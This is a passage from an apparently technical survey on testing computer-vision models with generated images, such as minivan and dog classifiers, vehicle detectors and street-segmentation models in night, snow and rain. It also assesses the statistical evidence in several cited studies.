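Attaoui and Pastore suggest having a program group similar images. Engineers then look at about five from each group and decide whether the errors matter. For example, if a Mars rover's model mistakes sand for a rock, the rover may just take a slightly longer path. For the street model, the engineers might notice that one group shows cars half hidden behind a wall on a bend. They would still need to know how much of a car can be hidden before the model misses it. The simulator has the position of every object, so it could calculate how much of the car is hidden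 in each archived scene, and the high-scoring scenes would help the engineers find the limit.

That limit would apply only to the appearance that Pix2PixHD had learned. The label map doesn't include light or weather, and the search doesn't vary them in the image. But according to *Example-Guided Style Consistent Image Synthesis from Semantic Labeling* (2019), Pix2PixHD can copy an object's appearance from an example, so a tester could try the same half-hidden car in white, black and the colour of the wall.

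For a complete vehicle, the simulated gap between cameras is only part of the problem. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) separates the perception gap, in the camera's images, from the actuation gap, in how the vehicle responds to commands. Translating images can reduce only the perception gap. DESIGNATE also scores single images, so, like DeepRoad, it can't show whether an error would cause a crash.

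Even for single images, the limit would need confirmation outside the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap and warn that making simulated images more realistic doesn't establish that simulated and physical tests will give the same result. For the street model, testers could park a car behind a real wall and photograph it with different amounts showing. They could then compare how much of the car must be visible for the model to detect it in the photographs and in the generated images.

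## Searching conditions that can be named in words

When testers search over simulator positions, style codes or latent directions, they have to look through the failing images and work out what the images have in common. With text-to-image diffusion models, they can instead write the condition first, such as "a brown dog in the city at night", then generate images of it and count the classifier's errors. If there are many errors, the failure already has a description that a user of the classifier can understand.

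In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) wrote an operational design domain as a prompt template. For minivans, the template had slots for viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which could be filled in 18,720 ways. They chose 1,230 of these so that every combination of values for any three attributes appeared at least once, and tested each with 16 images.

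One of the worst prompts asked for the rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. An older classifier, VGG16, classified 25% of these minivans as snowplows. Another, ViT-B/16, never made this error when only one attribute changed, but made it on 300 of 1,000 images with the full combination. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are often orange and photographed in snow, and that a rear view doesn't show that the plow is missing.

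A newer classifier, ConvNeXt-B, misclassified only 1% of the generated images, which Metzen and colleagues take as a sign that the images do show minivans. But they also found 16 real photographs that fit the description, and ConvNeXt-B classified six of them as snowplows. Sixteen hand-picked photographs are a small sample, but a tester who relied on the generated images would have approved ConvNeXt-B despite these errors.

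### Choosing the next combination to test

Diffusion models are slow, so testing thousands of combinations takes a long time. Le Coz and colleagues, who had earlier searched StyleGAN2's style space for what makes digits hard to read, reduced the number of tests with *Bayesian optimisation*, a search method suited to slow tests. A fast *surrogate model* predicts the results of tests not yet run, and an *acquisition rule* uses these predictions to select the next test.

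They studied one classifier, a ViT-B/16 trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. They added up its probabilities for 119 dog breeds to make a classifier that labels each photograph "dog" or "not dog". This dog classifier was right on more than 99% of ImageNet's validation photographs.

Their prompts combined four kinds of weather, seven locations, day or night, eight colours and three viewpoints, which makes 1,344 combinations. Removing impossible ones, such as a sunny night, left 1,032. The search starts with ten random combinations and then repeats four steps:

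1. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates images from the prompt for one combination.
2. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, compares each image with all 1,032 prompts. The program keeps the image only if its own prompt matches best, and continues until it has 50.
3. The classifier labels the 50 images, and the program records its accuracy.
4. The program refits the surrogate model to all the results so far and picks the next combination.

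The surrogate is a linear model called Lasso:

$$\hat a(s) = b + \sum_v w_v\, x_v(s)$$

Here $\hat a(s)$ is the predicted accuracy for combination $s$, and $x_v(s)$ is 1 if the combination includes the value $v$, such as "night", and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_v$ is how much the value $v$ adds to or subtracts from the predicted accuracy. Lasso penalizes large weights, so values that hardly affect the accuracy get a weight of zero.

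The table shows the process on eight combinations, with invented accuracies and without Lasso's penalty. The program has tested the first four.

| Combination | Measured accuracy | First prediction | Prediction after one more test |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, day, rain | 0.95 | – | – |
| Blue, day, rain | 0.85 | – | – |
| White, night, rain | 0.88 | – | – |
| White, day, fog | 0.93 | – | – |
| White, night, fog | Not tested | 0.86 | 0.83 |
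| Blue, day, fog | Not tested | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Blue, night, rain | Not tested | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Blue, night, fog | 0.70, tested fifth | 0.76 | – |

In the first four results, blue lowers accuracy by 0.10, night by 0.07 and fog by 0.02. The model therefore predicts an accuracy of 0.95 − 0.19 = 0.76 for a blue dog on a foggy night. This is the lowest of the four predictions, so the program tests that combination next. The measured accuracy is 0.70, which is lower than predicted. Refitting the model makes all three reductions larger, and the program will next test a blue dog on a rainy night.

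Le Coz and colleagues based their acquisition rule on *expected improvement*, which in this setting is

$$EI(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; a_{\min} - a(s))\right]$$

where $a_{\min}$ is the lowest accuracy found so far. Suppose it is 0.70. If the surrogate is certain that one combination will score 0.71, testing it offers no improvement. If another is equally likely to score 0.60 or 0.90, its expected improvement is half of 0.10, or 0.05, so the rule prefers it even though its average prediction is higher. But Lasso gives a single prediction with no measure of its uncertainty, so here the rule probably amounts to picking the lowest predicted accuracy.

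### How much the search saved

For comparison, Le Coz and colleagues first tested all 1,032 combinations, which took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, or about 12 minutes per combination. They then ran each search method ten times on the stored results and counted how many of the 103 worst combinations it found.

Bayesian optimisation found all 103 after about 300 tests according to one figure caption, or after about 40% of the combinations (some 410 tests) according to the text. That is 60 to 83 hours of computing. Random selection would need about 1,020 tests on average, barely fewer than testing every combination. A genetic algorithm came second. The combinatorial method that Metzen and colleagues had used did little better than random selection, and most of the 61 combinations it chose in one comparison had high accuracy.

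In real use, nobody has the full table, so the tester can't tell when the search has found the last bad combination. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that the search could miss a combination that is difficult for different reasons from the rest. For example, if orange, snow and a rear view are each harmless alone, a linear model predicts that the orange minivan seen from behind in snow is harmless too, so the search tests that combination late.

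The individual accuracies are also rough estimates. The classifier recognised 66% of the blue dogs seen from behind on a foggy night in the mountains, but with 50 images the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 78%. Averages such as "accuracy in snow" may be too low if they come from a partial search, because the program picked the combinations it tested for their low predicted accuracy.

### Redrawing the scene around a car

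A diffusion model can make different images from the same prompt, depending on the noise it starts from. In *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) searched for starting noise that produces images on which a vehicle detector fails. Their tool, AUTHENTICATION, starts with a photograph of a car. A segmentation model outlines the car, and a diffusion model, usually Stable Diffusion XL, redraws everything else to fit a prompt, such as an autumn scene with yellow leaves and fog.

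At each denoising step, the program adjusts the noise $\epsilon$ to make the detector do worse:

$$\epsilon_{\text{optimized}} = \epsilon + \alpha \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{od}}{\partial z_t} \cdot \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \epsilon}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{od}$ is the detector's loss, which is high when its boxes or class names are wrong, and $z_t$ is the unfinished image in the latent space. The two fractions together are the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Computing this gradient requires access to the detector's weights, whereas the method of Le Coz and colleagues requires only the classifier's outputs.

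Because the car's pixels stay the same, the generator can't erase the car or change its shape. But the car also keeps the light and weather of the original photo, so a car photographed at noon can still look sunlit on a dark road, and a car in a generated fog or snow scene can have no fog in front of it or no snow on its roof.

The researchers examined 81 car images that caused failures. Some contained more than one type.

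| Failure | Images | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| The detector missed the car | 46 | Often low contrast, with fog or rain |
| It reported an object that wasn't there | 27 | Often near trees or roadside signs |
| It gave the car the wrong class | 24 | Often road visible behind the roof, so that the car passed for a truck |

The second type is the hardest to verify because the generator draws the background and sometimes adds strange objects. If it draws something that looks like a second car, reporting it is correct.

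Steering the noise also weakens the link between the failure and the words in the prompt. Two images can share the prompt "foggy road" when the detector misclassifies only one, so fog alone doesn't explain the failure. Zarei and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to explain each result from a heat map of the regions that influenced the detector's output. Its captions suggested a likely misclassification in all but one of the real car images, although the detector had misclassified none of them.

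### Five failures in 76 images

Zarei and colleagues report that 6.58% of generated images caused failures, but not how many images that percentage is based on. They then compare 76 generated car images with the original photograph. Five failures among 76 images would be 6.58%, and no smaller set can give that percentage, so this is very likely the count.

Other numbers in the paper are less consistent. At a rate of 6.58%, finding 81 failing car images would take about 1,230 attempts. Among the 76 images, the lowest confidence for a correct car detection was 0.58. None of the five failures was therefore a missed car, unless that figure excludes missed cars or the detector's threshold for reporting a car was above 0.58.

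For five out of 76, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from 2.8% to 14.5%. This estimates how often the tool succeeds with one photograph of a car, not how often the detector fails on roads. The paper gives no failure rate for images made without steering, and five failures are too few to show that steering works. Even if 76 unsteered images had caused no failures, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time.

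There are also too few images to rank the conditions. The prompts covered about ten conditions, including snow, night and glare, so each would have around eight images if the researchers divided them evenly. A detector that passed all eight snow images could still fail on up to 31% of such images. The five failures do show that the detector can fail on images of this kind, and they give developers something to look for in real photographs.

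Zarei and colleagues found no significant difference between failing and non-failing images in their similarity to the original photograph, and take this as evidence that the failing images are about as realistic as the others. They don't name a statistical test. With five images in one group and 71 in the other, a standard test would miss a difference of one standard deviation about four times in ten.

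A larger sample wouldn't fix the argument, because the scores measure difference from a photograph rather than realism. The tool is supposed to replace the background, so a perfect snow scene would differ greatly from a photograph taken in summer. Even if the two groups are alike, they could be equally unrealistic.

### When the picture doesn't match the prompt

A failure described in words is useful only if the generated image matches the description. In a simple test with 100 combinations of car type, colour and background, Metzen and colleagues used CLIP to estimate that about 89% of images matched their prompt. Newer generators aren't always better at matching prompts. When Metzen and colleagues planted known errors in a classifier, they found them much more reliably with Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with version 2.1, which Le Coz and colleagues later used.

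CLIP filtering removes many images that don't match their prompts, but it doesn't check whether the images are realistic. Nearly all of Le Coz and colleagues' images of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night looked like cartoons, and a cartoon can still match the prompt. The problem disappeared when they replaced rain with snow. The generator also adds objects that the prompt doesn't mention, such as sunglasses at the beach and umbrellas in the rain, so sunglasses may be the reason a classifier does badly on beach images.

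*FailureAtlas* (2025) applies the same kind of exploration to the text-to-image models themselves, mapping what they fail to draw. Testers could use such a map to leave out prompts their generator can't draw.

Another solution is to label each image by what it actually shows. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) generated 5,453 aerial images with Google's Imagen 3 and used a second model to label each one by scene, season and weather. Vehicle detectors did worst on urban and industrial scenes, and they also did poorly on real images of those scenes. Adding a couple of thousand real images of a weak type of scene to the training data improved detection scores by up to 13%. This is much better evidence than a similarity score, because the researchers could use the named condition to decide which real images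 to collect, and those images improved the detectors.

### Conditions that nobody listed

A search through listed attributes can't find a failure caused by something that isn't on the list, and the gaps can be hard to notice. For dogs, 1,032 is exactly the number of combinations left after removing every sunny night and, for dogs inside a house, all weather except sunshine. If Le Coz and colleagues used these two filters, together they ruled out every test of a dog indoors at night.

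*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of conditions but lets the search extend it. In one test, a driving model was not supposed to accelerate when another vehicle was close ahead. The program replaced that vehicle with others, and a vision-language model looked for features shared by the images that caused failures. The program then varied colour and vehicle type separately. Changing the vehicle to blue, green or teal consistently caused failures. Teal had not been on the list, but it is a modest discovery because it lies between blue and green.

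*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025; a different Li from TACTIC's) uses a language model to propose attributes that might matter, rather than taking them from a list. The language model generates images with and without an attribute and revises its hypothesis if the scores don't fit. It found that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, so YOLOv8 might find it harder to detect a pedestrian crossing elsewhere. But the language model's assumptions limit which attributes it tests, and it tends to stop too early. In five test models that responded strongly to either of two attributes, it found both attributes in only one model.

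Some conditions are hard to describe in a prompt even when the tester knows about them. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes pasting generated objects into street photographs at random positions on the road. The detectors repeatedly missed objects in certain regions of the image, and position seemed to matter more than what the object was. A tester can search for such regions by varying the object's coordinates, as in a simulator, and use the prompt only to describe the object's appearance.

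## Predicting how segmentation models perform in bad weather

In the searches described so far, testers looked for images on which one model fails. A developer may instead want to know which of several segmentation models will work best at night, but have no labelled night photographs to test them on. The developer could generate images of streets at night and compute each model's mIoU on them, but this helps only if those scores predict the models' scores on real night photographs.

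Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, tested whether a model's scores on generated images predict its scores on real photographs. Most of the team worked at valeo.ai, the AI laboratory of the car-parts maker Valeo. They chose conditions for which labelled photographs already existed, so that they could compare the two sets of scores, and did not use those photographs in generating the test images.

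### From a label map to a snowy street

Like DESIGNATE, the method generates images from label maps, but it uses Stable Diffusion, which can take the weather from a text prompt. To make Stable Diffusion follow the label map as well, the researchers added *ControlNet*, a trainable copy of part of the model that accepts a second input. The process has four steps:

1. A captioning program describes each training photograph in Cityscapes, the collection of European street photographs.
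2. ControlNet learns to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 rebuild each photograph from its caption and label map.
3. To make a test image, the program takes a caption and label map from the Cityscapes validation set and adds a condition to the caption, such as "in snow".
4. Stable Diffusion turns noise into an image over 25 steps, guided by the caption and the map.

An image takes about four seconds on an RTX 2080 graphics card. Loiseau and colleagues have published their code, and a tester can switch the condition by changing one word in a command.

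ControlNet's training images include no snowy streets. It relies on what Stable Diffusion learned about snow from its own, much larger training collection. That collection included photographs of bad weather, so a tester doesn't have to supply any.

Snow also makes the labels less certain. If the generated snow covers a kerb, the label map still shows the boundary between road and pavement. Loiseau and colleagues point out that the people who labelled the real snow photographs had clear pictures showing what lay underneath. But they could also mark a region as ambiguous, and the generated images have no such label.

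### Forty models in five conditions

The researchers collected 40 publicly available segmentation models trained only on Cityscapes. The real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night came from the ACDC dataset, and those of Indian streets came from the Indian Driving Dataset.

For each condition, every model has a score on generated images, $x_i$, and one on real photographs, $y_i$. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the 40 pairs follow a straight line:

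$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation coefficient is 1 if the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if they have no linear relation. As a baseline, the researchers also correlated the real scores with the models' scores on ordinary Cityscapes validation photographs, which a developer would already have.

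| Condition | Correlation of ordinary Cityscapes scores with real scores | Correlation of generated-image scores with real scores |
|---|---|---|
| India | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 |

For India and fog, a developer would have done as well or slightly better without generated images. For night, the generated images made predictions much better. A straight line fitted to the ordinary scores accounts for 15% of the variation in real scores (the squared correlation), compared with 72% for the generated scores. With 40 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.09 to 0.63 with ordinary scores and 0.73 to 0.92 with generated ones. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the models were independent, and eight of the models are versions of one design, SegFormer.

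Loiseau and colleagues tried up to 2,000 images per condition and found that about 500 were enough for the correlation to stabilize. Generating 500 images takes just over half an hour. But 500 may be too few for a rare class, such as buses.

Correlations are mostly lower for single classes than for the mIoU. At night, the correlation was 0.82 for buildings, 0.72 for people and 0.71 for cars, but only 0.32 for buses. For bicycles in India it was −0.16. Loiseau and colleagues note that buses seldom appear in the night data and bicycles seldom appear in the India data. In rain, the correlation was 0.86 for the mIoU but 0.52 for people, so the ranking is much less reliable for a developer who mainly needs to find pedestrians in rain.

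### Telling two groups of models apart

The overall correlation may also be of little use for comparing similar models. For each of seven architectures, the researchers reported how the model that did best on Cityscapes scored on real night photographs. The four convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of pixels, scored between 12% and 17%. The three transformers, a newer design that can relate distant parts of an image directly, scored between 31% and 40%.

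Scoring every transformer 1 and every convolutional network 0, without generating any images, gives a correlation of 0.96 with the real night scores across these seven models. However, these scores can't help a developer choose between two transformers.

Loiseau and colleagues' images do better than this. The paper reports that scores on the generated night images rose fairly consistently from the worst of the seven models to the best, so the images also gave some information about how models compare within each group. A separate correlation for the transformers alone would show how much information they gave about that group.

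### A GAN, a fog simulator and two diffusion models

In the same study, the researchers compared a GAN, TSIT, with two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL. TSIT is an image-to-image translator that needed real bad-weather images for training. The researchers also computed the FID between each set of test images and the real photographs. A lower FID means the images are more similar.

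| Measure | Test images | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real scores | TSIT | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| | Stable Diffusion XL | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| FID to real photographs | Unaltered Cityscapes | 236.5 | 188.3 | 194.8 |
| | TSIT | 254.2 | 223.2 | 225.6 |
| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 180.2 | 177.5 | 164.5 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the higher correlation in all three conditions, but by no more than 0.04, which is well within the uncertainty from testing 40 models. The GAN predicted real scores about as well, but a developer who has no night photographs can't train it.

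Measured by FID, TSIT's night streets were less like real night streets than daytime photographs were, yet they predicted the night scores far better. Loiseau and colleagues attribute the high FID values partly to differences in street layout between Cityscapes and ACDC. As with the retina images discussed earlier, a tester who chose images by FID could have rejected a useful set.

For fog, the researchers also tried a simulator based on the physics of light. Its correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.89 for Stable Diffusion XL. Such a simulator takes expert knowledge to build and covers only one kind of weather. Stable Diffusion XL also raised the correlation for India from 0.71 to 0.93, so the weak results in the first table seem to come from Stable Diffusion 1.5 rather than from the method.

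### The right order and the wrong score

A correlation of 1 would still not mean that the generated scores are correct. Suppose a developer needs a night mIoU of at least 60% and tests four models:

| Model | Score on generated night images | Score on real night photographs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 35% |
| B | 58% | 43% |
| C | 66% | 51% |
| D | 72% | 57% |

The models rank in the same order on generated and real images, and the correlation is exactly 1, but every score is 15 points higher on the generated images. This difference doesn't affect $r$, because the formula subtracts the average from each set of scores, which removes the 15 points. D is the best choice of the four, but the developer would be wrong to use it at night, because all four models fail on real images, even though C and D pass on generated ones.

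The error need not be the same for every model either. Loiseau and colleagues give the snow scores of four of their models:

| Model | Ordinary Cityscapes | Generated snow | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 69.5% | 34.4% | 36.6% |
| DeepLab | 80.8% | 40.7% | 45.0% |
| SegFormer | 80.9% | 43.9% | 57.3% |
| SETR | 76.9% | 46.5% | 61.7% |

Scores on the generated images again rank the models correctly, while the ordinary scores put SETR third. But the scores on generated images are too low, by 2 points for MobileNet and 15 for SETR. At night they seem to be too high. Judging by the scales of the charts, scores ran from somewhat above 20% to nearly 50% on generated night images and from about 10% to 40% on real ones. A developer who concluded from the snow results that generated images are too hard would overestimate how well models perform at night.

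If the developer has real scores for some models, they could fit a line and use it to correct the generated scores of new ones. With a correlation of 0.85, and real scores that vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error of the corrected score is about 5 points, so when the prediction is 65%, the real score could be 55% or 75%. The correction also requires real photographs of the condition, and a developer who has those can test the new model on them directly.

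The correlation is therefore good evidence for choosing between models, but it does not by itself show that the chosen model is fit for use at night. The best of the seven had an mIoU of only 40% on real night images. Loiseau and colleagues recommend using generated images first, to filter out weak prototypes before more expensive tests, and their results support this. They also imagine such images one day replacing real ones altogether. That would require a model's scores on generated and real images to agree, which would be hardest to show for the rarest conditions. The researchers also generated flooded streets and burning buildings, and the stronger models visibly did better on them, but nobody has a large set of labelled photographs of floods and fires for comparison.

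### Confidence and unfamiliar objects

Generated images can also correct a model's confidence. *Temperature scaling* divides a model's raw scores by a number, $T$, before they are converted to probabilities. If two classes have raw scores of 2 and 0, the model gives the first a probability of 0.88. With $T = 2$, the scores become 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.73, but the model still predicts the first class.

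Loiseau and colleagues chose the temperatures on generated images and measured the calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, on real ones. The error fell for 72.5% of the models in India, 92.5% in fog, 100% in rain, 95% in snow and 90% at night. Choosing the temperatures on real photographs of each condition gave better results. Generated images of 28 places and kinds of weather that ChatGPT suggested worked about as well as generated images of the condition itself, and they improved calibration in rain even without the rain prompt.

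In another test, the researchers used Stable Diffusion to add objects that Cityscapes has no class for, such as zebras and bathtubs, and checked whether the 40 models became uncertain about them. They also added cars as a control. The models responded to the generated cars much as they do to real ones, so generated pixels alone did not explain their uncertainty about the other objects.

The quality of the images mattered for this test. The program made 23,040 images, and people picked out 656 of the best. On one standard measure of how well a model's uncertainty separates unfamiliar objects from the rest of the scene, the correlation with real results was 0.63 for all the images and 0.84 for the selected ones. But the selection made almost no difference when the researchers trained a detector of unfamiliar objects on the images. When the detector marked 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, it wrongly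 marked 11.8% of the other pixels before this training, 8.1% after training on the selected images and 8.2% after training on all of them. Images that are too poor for testing can therefore still be useful for training.

### How well do simple filters predict?

Filters need much less computation than generators. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether filters could predict how models perform in real conditions. They applied the 15 standard ImageNet-C filters to Cityscapes validation photographs, at the middle of five severity levels, and compared the scores of Cityscapes-trained models on these images with their scores on ACDC.

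| Filter | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

They conclude from the average that nobody needs to photograph real conditions. This is too strong, as they partly acknowledge when they discuss the individual filters. A developer choosing a model for night driving would learn almost nothing from the brightness filter, because it adds no headlights or street lamps.

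The snow filter predicts scores in real snow about as well as Stable Diffusion did in the valeo.ai study, even though its pictures look quite unlike real snow to a person. The frost filter, which lays a picture of frost over the street, predicts scores in fog much better than the fog filter does. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and fog may look similar to a model. Some models may also be more robust in general and do better on almost any damaged image, so two tests could agree without testing the same thing. A tester could check for this by correlating scores on generated night images with scores on real fog images. If the correlation were as high as it is with scores on real night images, the generated images would be measuring general robustness rather than performance in the dark.

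The correlation also depends on which models the tester compares. Loiseau and colleagues tested their 40 models with an ImageNet-C-style fog filter and found a correlation of 0.70, twice the value that Agnihotri and colleagues found. Both studies used real photographs from the same collection, but the filter's severity may have differed. Even at 0.70, the filter was a worse predictor than unaltered Cityscapes photographs, which reached 0.78.

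### Changing one object at a time

Weather changes the whole image, but a segmentation model may also fail because an object such as a bus has an unusual colour or position. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline, Gen4Seg, that edits real photographs in both ways. They used it to make two benchmarks, Pascal-EA and COCO-EA, each with eight groups of changes.

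To change appearance, Gen4Seg uses a vision-language model to describe the photograph, for example as a white horse on grass. A language model then changes one attribute in the description, such as the colour, and a diffusion model edits the photograph to match. Gen4Seg can change colour, material, style or weather this way. Ordinary editing programs tend to alter the surroundings as well, so Gen4Seg uses the object's label mask to keep the change inside the object's outline, and the old labels still apply. To change geometry, Gen4Seg moves or resizes the object and uses a diffusion model to fill in the background behind it.

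Yin and colleagues tested 13 segmentation models. Some were *open-vocabulary* models, which train on huge datasets and can segment any kind of object a user names. These were no more robust than conventional models when objects changed size or position. The researchers also studied four common ways of varying training images. Methods such as CutOut, which blanks out part of each image, and CutMix, which pastes in part of another, helped little against changes in appearance. Training on Gen4Seg's images improved results on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data.

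Gen4Seg discards poor images automatically and then uses a separate segmentation model to exclude doubtful regions from the score. Like DESIGNATE's relevance filter, this could hide real failures, especially those caused by a weakness that all the models share.

### Rain streaks and wet roads

In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) compared the scores themselves, which the correlations leave out. Their tool, CascadeRS, adds rain to a photograph by fixed rules instead of a trained image generator. Two existing models estimate the distance of every pixel and find the road and pavement. The program then adds four effects in order:

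1. It mirrors the scene above the road, blurs it and blends it into the ground as a reflection.
2. It adds irregular puddles, but only on the ground.
3. It adds fog.
4. It draws ten layers of rain streaks, with longer and brighter streaks close to the camera.

For the fog, the program computes each pixel as

$$I' = I\,t + A\,(1-t)$$

where $I$ is the original brightness, $A$ is the brightness of the fog and $t$ is the share of light that gets through. Take a dark car with a brightness of 0.2, in fog with a brightness of 0.9. Close to the camera, where $t$ is 0.9, the car's brightness becomes 0.27. Far away, where $t$ is 0.5, it becomes 0.55, and the car starts to fade into the fog.

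Tijink and colleagues asked 77 people to judge the images. The participants gave one of the top two marks for realism to 61% of CascadeRS images and 60% of images from TPSeNCE, a GAN that generates rain. The gap was wider when they ranked images of the same street, with CascadeRS scoring 2,015 points and TPSeNCE 1,718. The comparison somewhat favoured the GAN, because the researchers had first removed its worse images, such as those with puddles in the wrong place.

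They then ran three segmentation models on the images and compared the results with those for ACDC's real rain. The models scored about the same on the GAN's images as in clear weather, and also on images from a rule-based method that draws streaks and fog but no wet ground. On images from another method, which draws extreme streaks, they scored far lower than in real rain. On CascadeRS's images, one model's scores largely overlapped with its scores in real rain, while the other two models scored lower, especially at high intensity.

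A developer who tested a model on the GAN's rain would therefore have thought the model safer in rain than it is. FID would not have revealed this, because the GAN's images were closer on average to ACDC's rain, with a score of 112, compared with 123 for CascadeRS's images and 118 for unaltered dry photographs.

Tijink and colleagues also added the effects one at a time. Reflections lowered segmentation scores the most, and puddles lowered them slightly further. Tests that only draw lines of rain over a dry street, as *DeepTest* did, leave out these reflections.

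Training on the images helped mainly with wet ground. When CascadeRS images made up 9% of the training set, the SegFormer-B2 model's IoU in real rain, weighted by each class's pixel count, rose from 0.78 to 0.81, but its ordinary mIoU stayed at 0.43. With 30% rain images, its IoU rose by 0.10 for road and 0.13 for pavement but tended to fall for rarer classes such as bus and bicycle. An object detector, which has no road or pavement class, did not benefit consistently.

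Unlike TACTIC, CascadeRS has a single setting for intensity, from 0 to 100, so a developer can find the point at which a model's score drops below the required level. But the setting is not in millimetres of rain an hour, so if a model fails at 60, the developer would still have to photograph streets next to a rain gauge to find out what rainfall rate that setting corresponds to.

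## Filling gaps in a test set and checking the added images

The Loiseau and Tijink teams could compare their generated weather with large collections of labelled photographs. Someone hired to test a finished model usually has much less data, often just one test set and no access to the training data. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure developed at the American software company Kitware for such evaluators. It finds a condition that is rare in the test set, generates more images of it and checks them before adding them to the set, without retraining the model.

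The researchers tried the method on two collections. Caltech Camera Traps contains photographs from wildlife cameras, and a classifier has to decide whether each one shows an animal. The day images are in colour, but most of the night images are grey infrared. BDD100K contains photographs taken from cars, in which a detector has to find objects. The researchers created the gap themselves by keeping only 100 night images in each test set, alongside 864 day images for Caltech Camera Traps and 1,000 for BDD100K. They could then compare the generated images with the real ones they had left out.

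### Finding the missing condition

A vision-language model compares each image with a short description of day and one of night, and the program assigns whichever matches better, so the test sets don't need to come with labels for the time of day. The program does the same for seven other pairs, such as clear and rainy or sharp and blurry. It labelled 99 wildlife images as night, about 95% of them correctly, and 101 driving images as night, about 98% of them correctly.

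A rare condition is worth filling only if it affects the model. To estimate this, the program records a recognition network's internal features for every image and sorts the images into six clusters with similar features. *Cluster recall* is the share of a condition's images that fall in the cluster holding the most of them:

$$R_c = \frac{\max_j n_{c,j}}{n_c}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of images with condition $c$, and $n_{c,j}$ is the number of those in cluster $j$. This invented test set has 1,000 images:

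| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Cluster recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 300 | 200 | 150 | 150 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Night | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 80 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| Blurry | 30 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 30/100 = 0.30 |
| Day | 295 | 195 | 146 | 147 | 97 | 20 | 295/900 = 0.33 |

Night images mostly share a cluster, so darkness changes the features. Blurry images are spread across the clusters in the same way as the whole set, so blur has no visible effect. The day condition scores low because 900 images can't fit into one cluster. Hashemi and colleagues consider this low score useful because they are looking for rare conditions.

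In the real test sets, night had the highest cluster recall, at 79% for the wildlife cameras and 81% for the cars. Winter came second for the wildlife cameras at 60%, and rain came second for the cars at 50%. The winter and rain figures are hard to interpret without the cluster sizes, because if one cluster held 60% of all images, a condition with no effect would also score about 60%. A fairer measure would compare the share of a condition's images that fall in the cluster with the share of all images that do. For night in the invented example, these shares are 80% and 10%.

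Cluster recall also measures a change in features, not in errors. For the driving images, those features came from ResNet-18, a general-purpose network, rather than from the detectors under test.

### Making night photographs from day ones

To fill the gap, the program turns the day photographs into night ones with CycleGAN-Turbo, which Parmar, Park and colleagues introduced in *One-Step Image Translation with Text-to-Image Models* (2024). They started with Stable Diffusion Turbo, a diffusion model that makes an image in one step instead of dozens, and gave it a photograph in place of random noise. They kept most of its weights fixed and trained a small number of added ones as in a GAN, using CycleGAN's objectives, which include a penalty for changes to a photograph after it is translated to the other time of day and back. The same network translates in both directions, and the caption "Driving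 in the day" or "Driving in the night" sets which.

Stable Diffusion shrinks an image's height and width eightfold before processing it, which can erase street signs and distant cars. Parmar and colleagues' model, CycleGAN-Turbo, adds connections that carry fine detail from the original photograph past this step. When converting daytime driving images to night, it had an FID of 31.3 against real night photographs, compared with 36.3 for CycleGAN (lower is better). People preferred its images in 54% of comparisons, so the improvement for this task is modest.

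The translator still needs real photographs of the condition it imitates, although they need no labels. The FID was 31.3 with 27,971 night images for training, 31.8 with 100, and 42.4 with 10. An evaluator could therefore collect about 100 night photographs and train a translator, but could not fill a gap for a condition that nobody has photographed.

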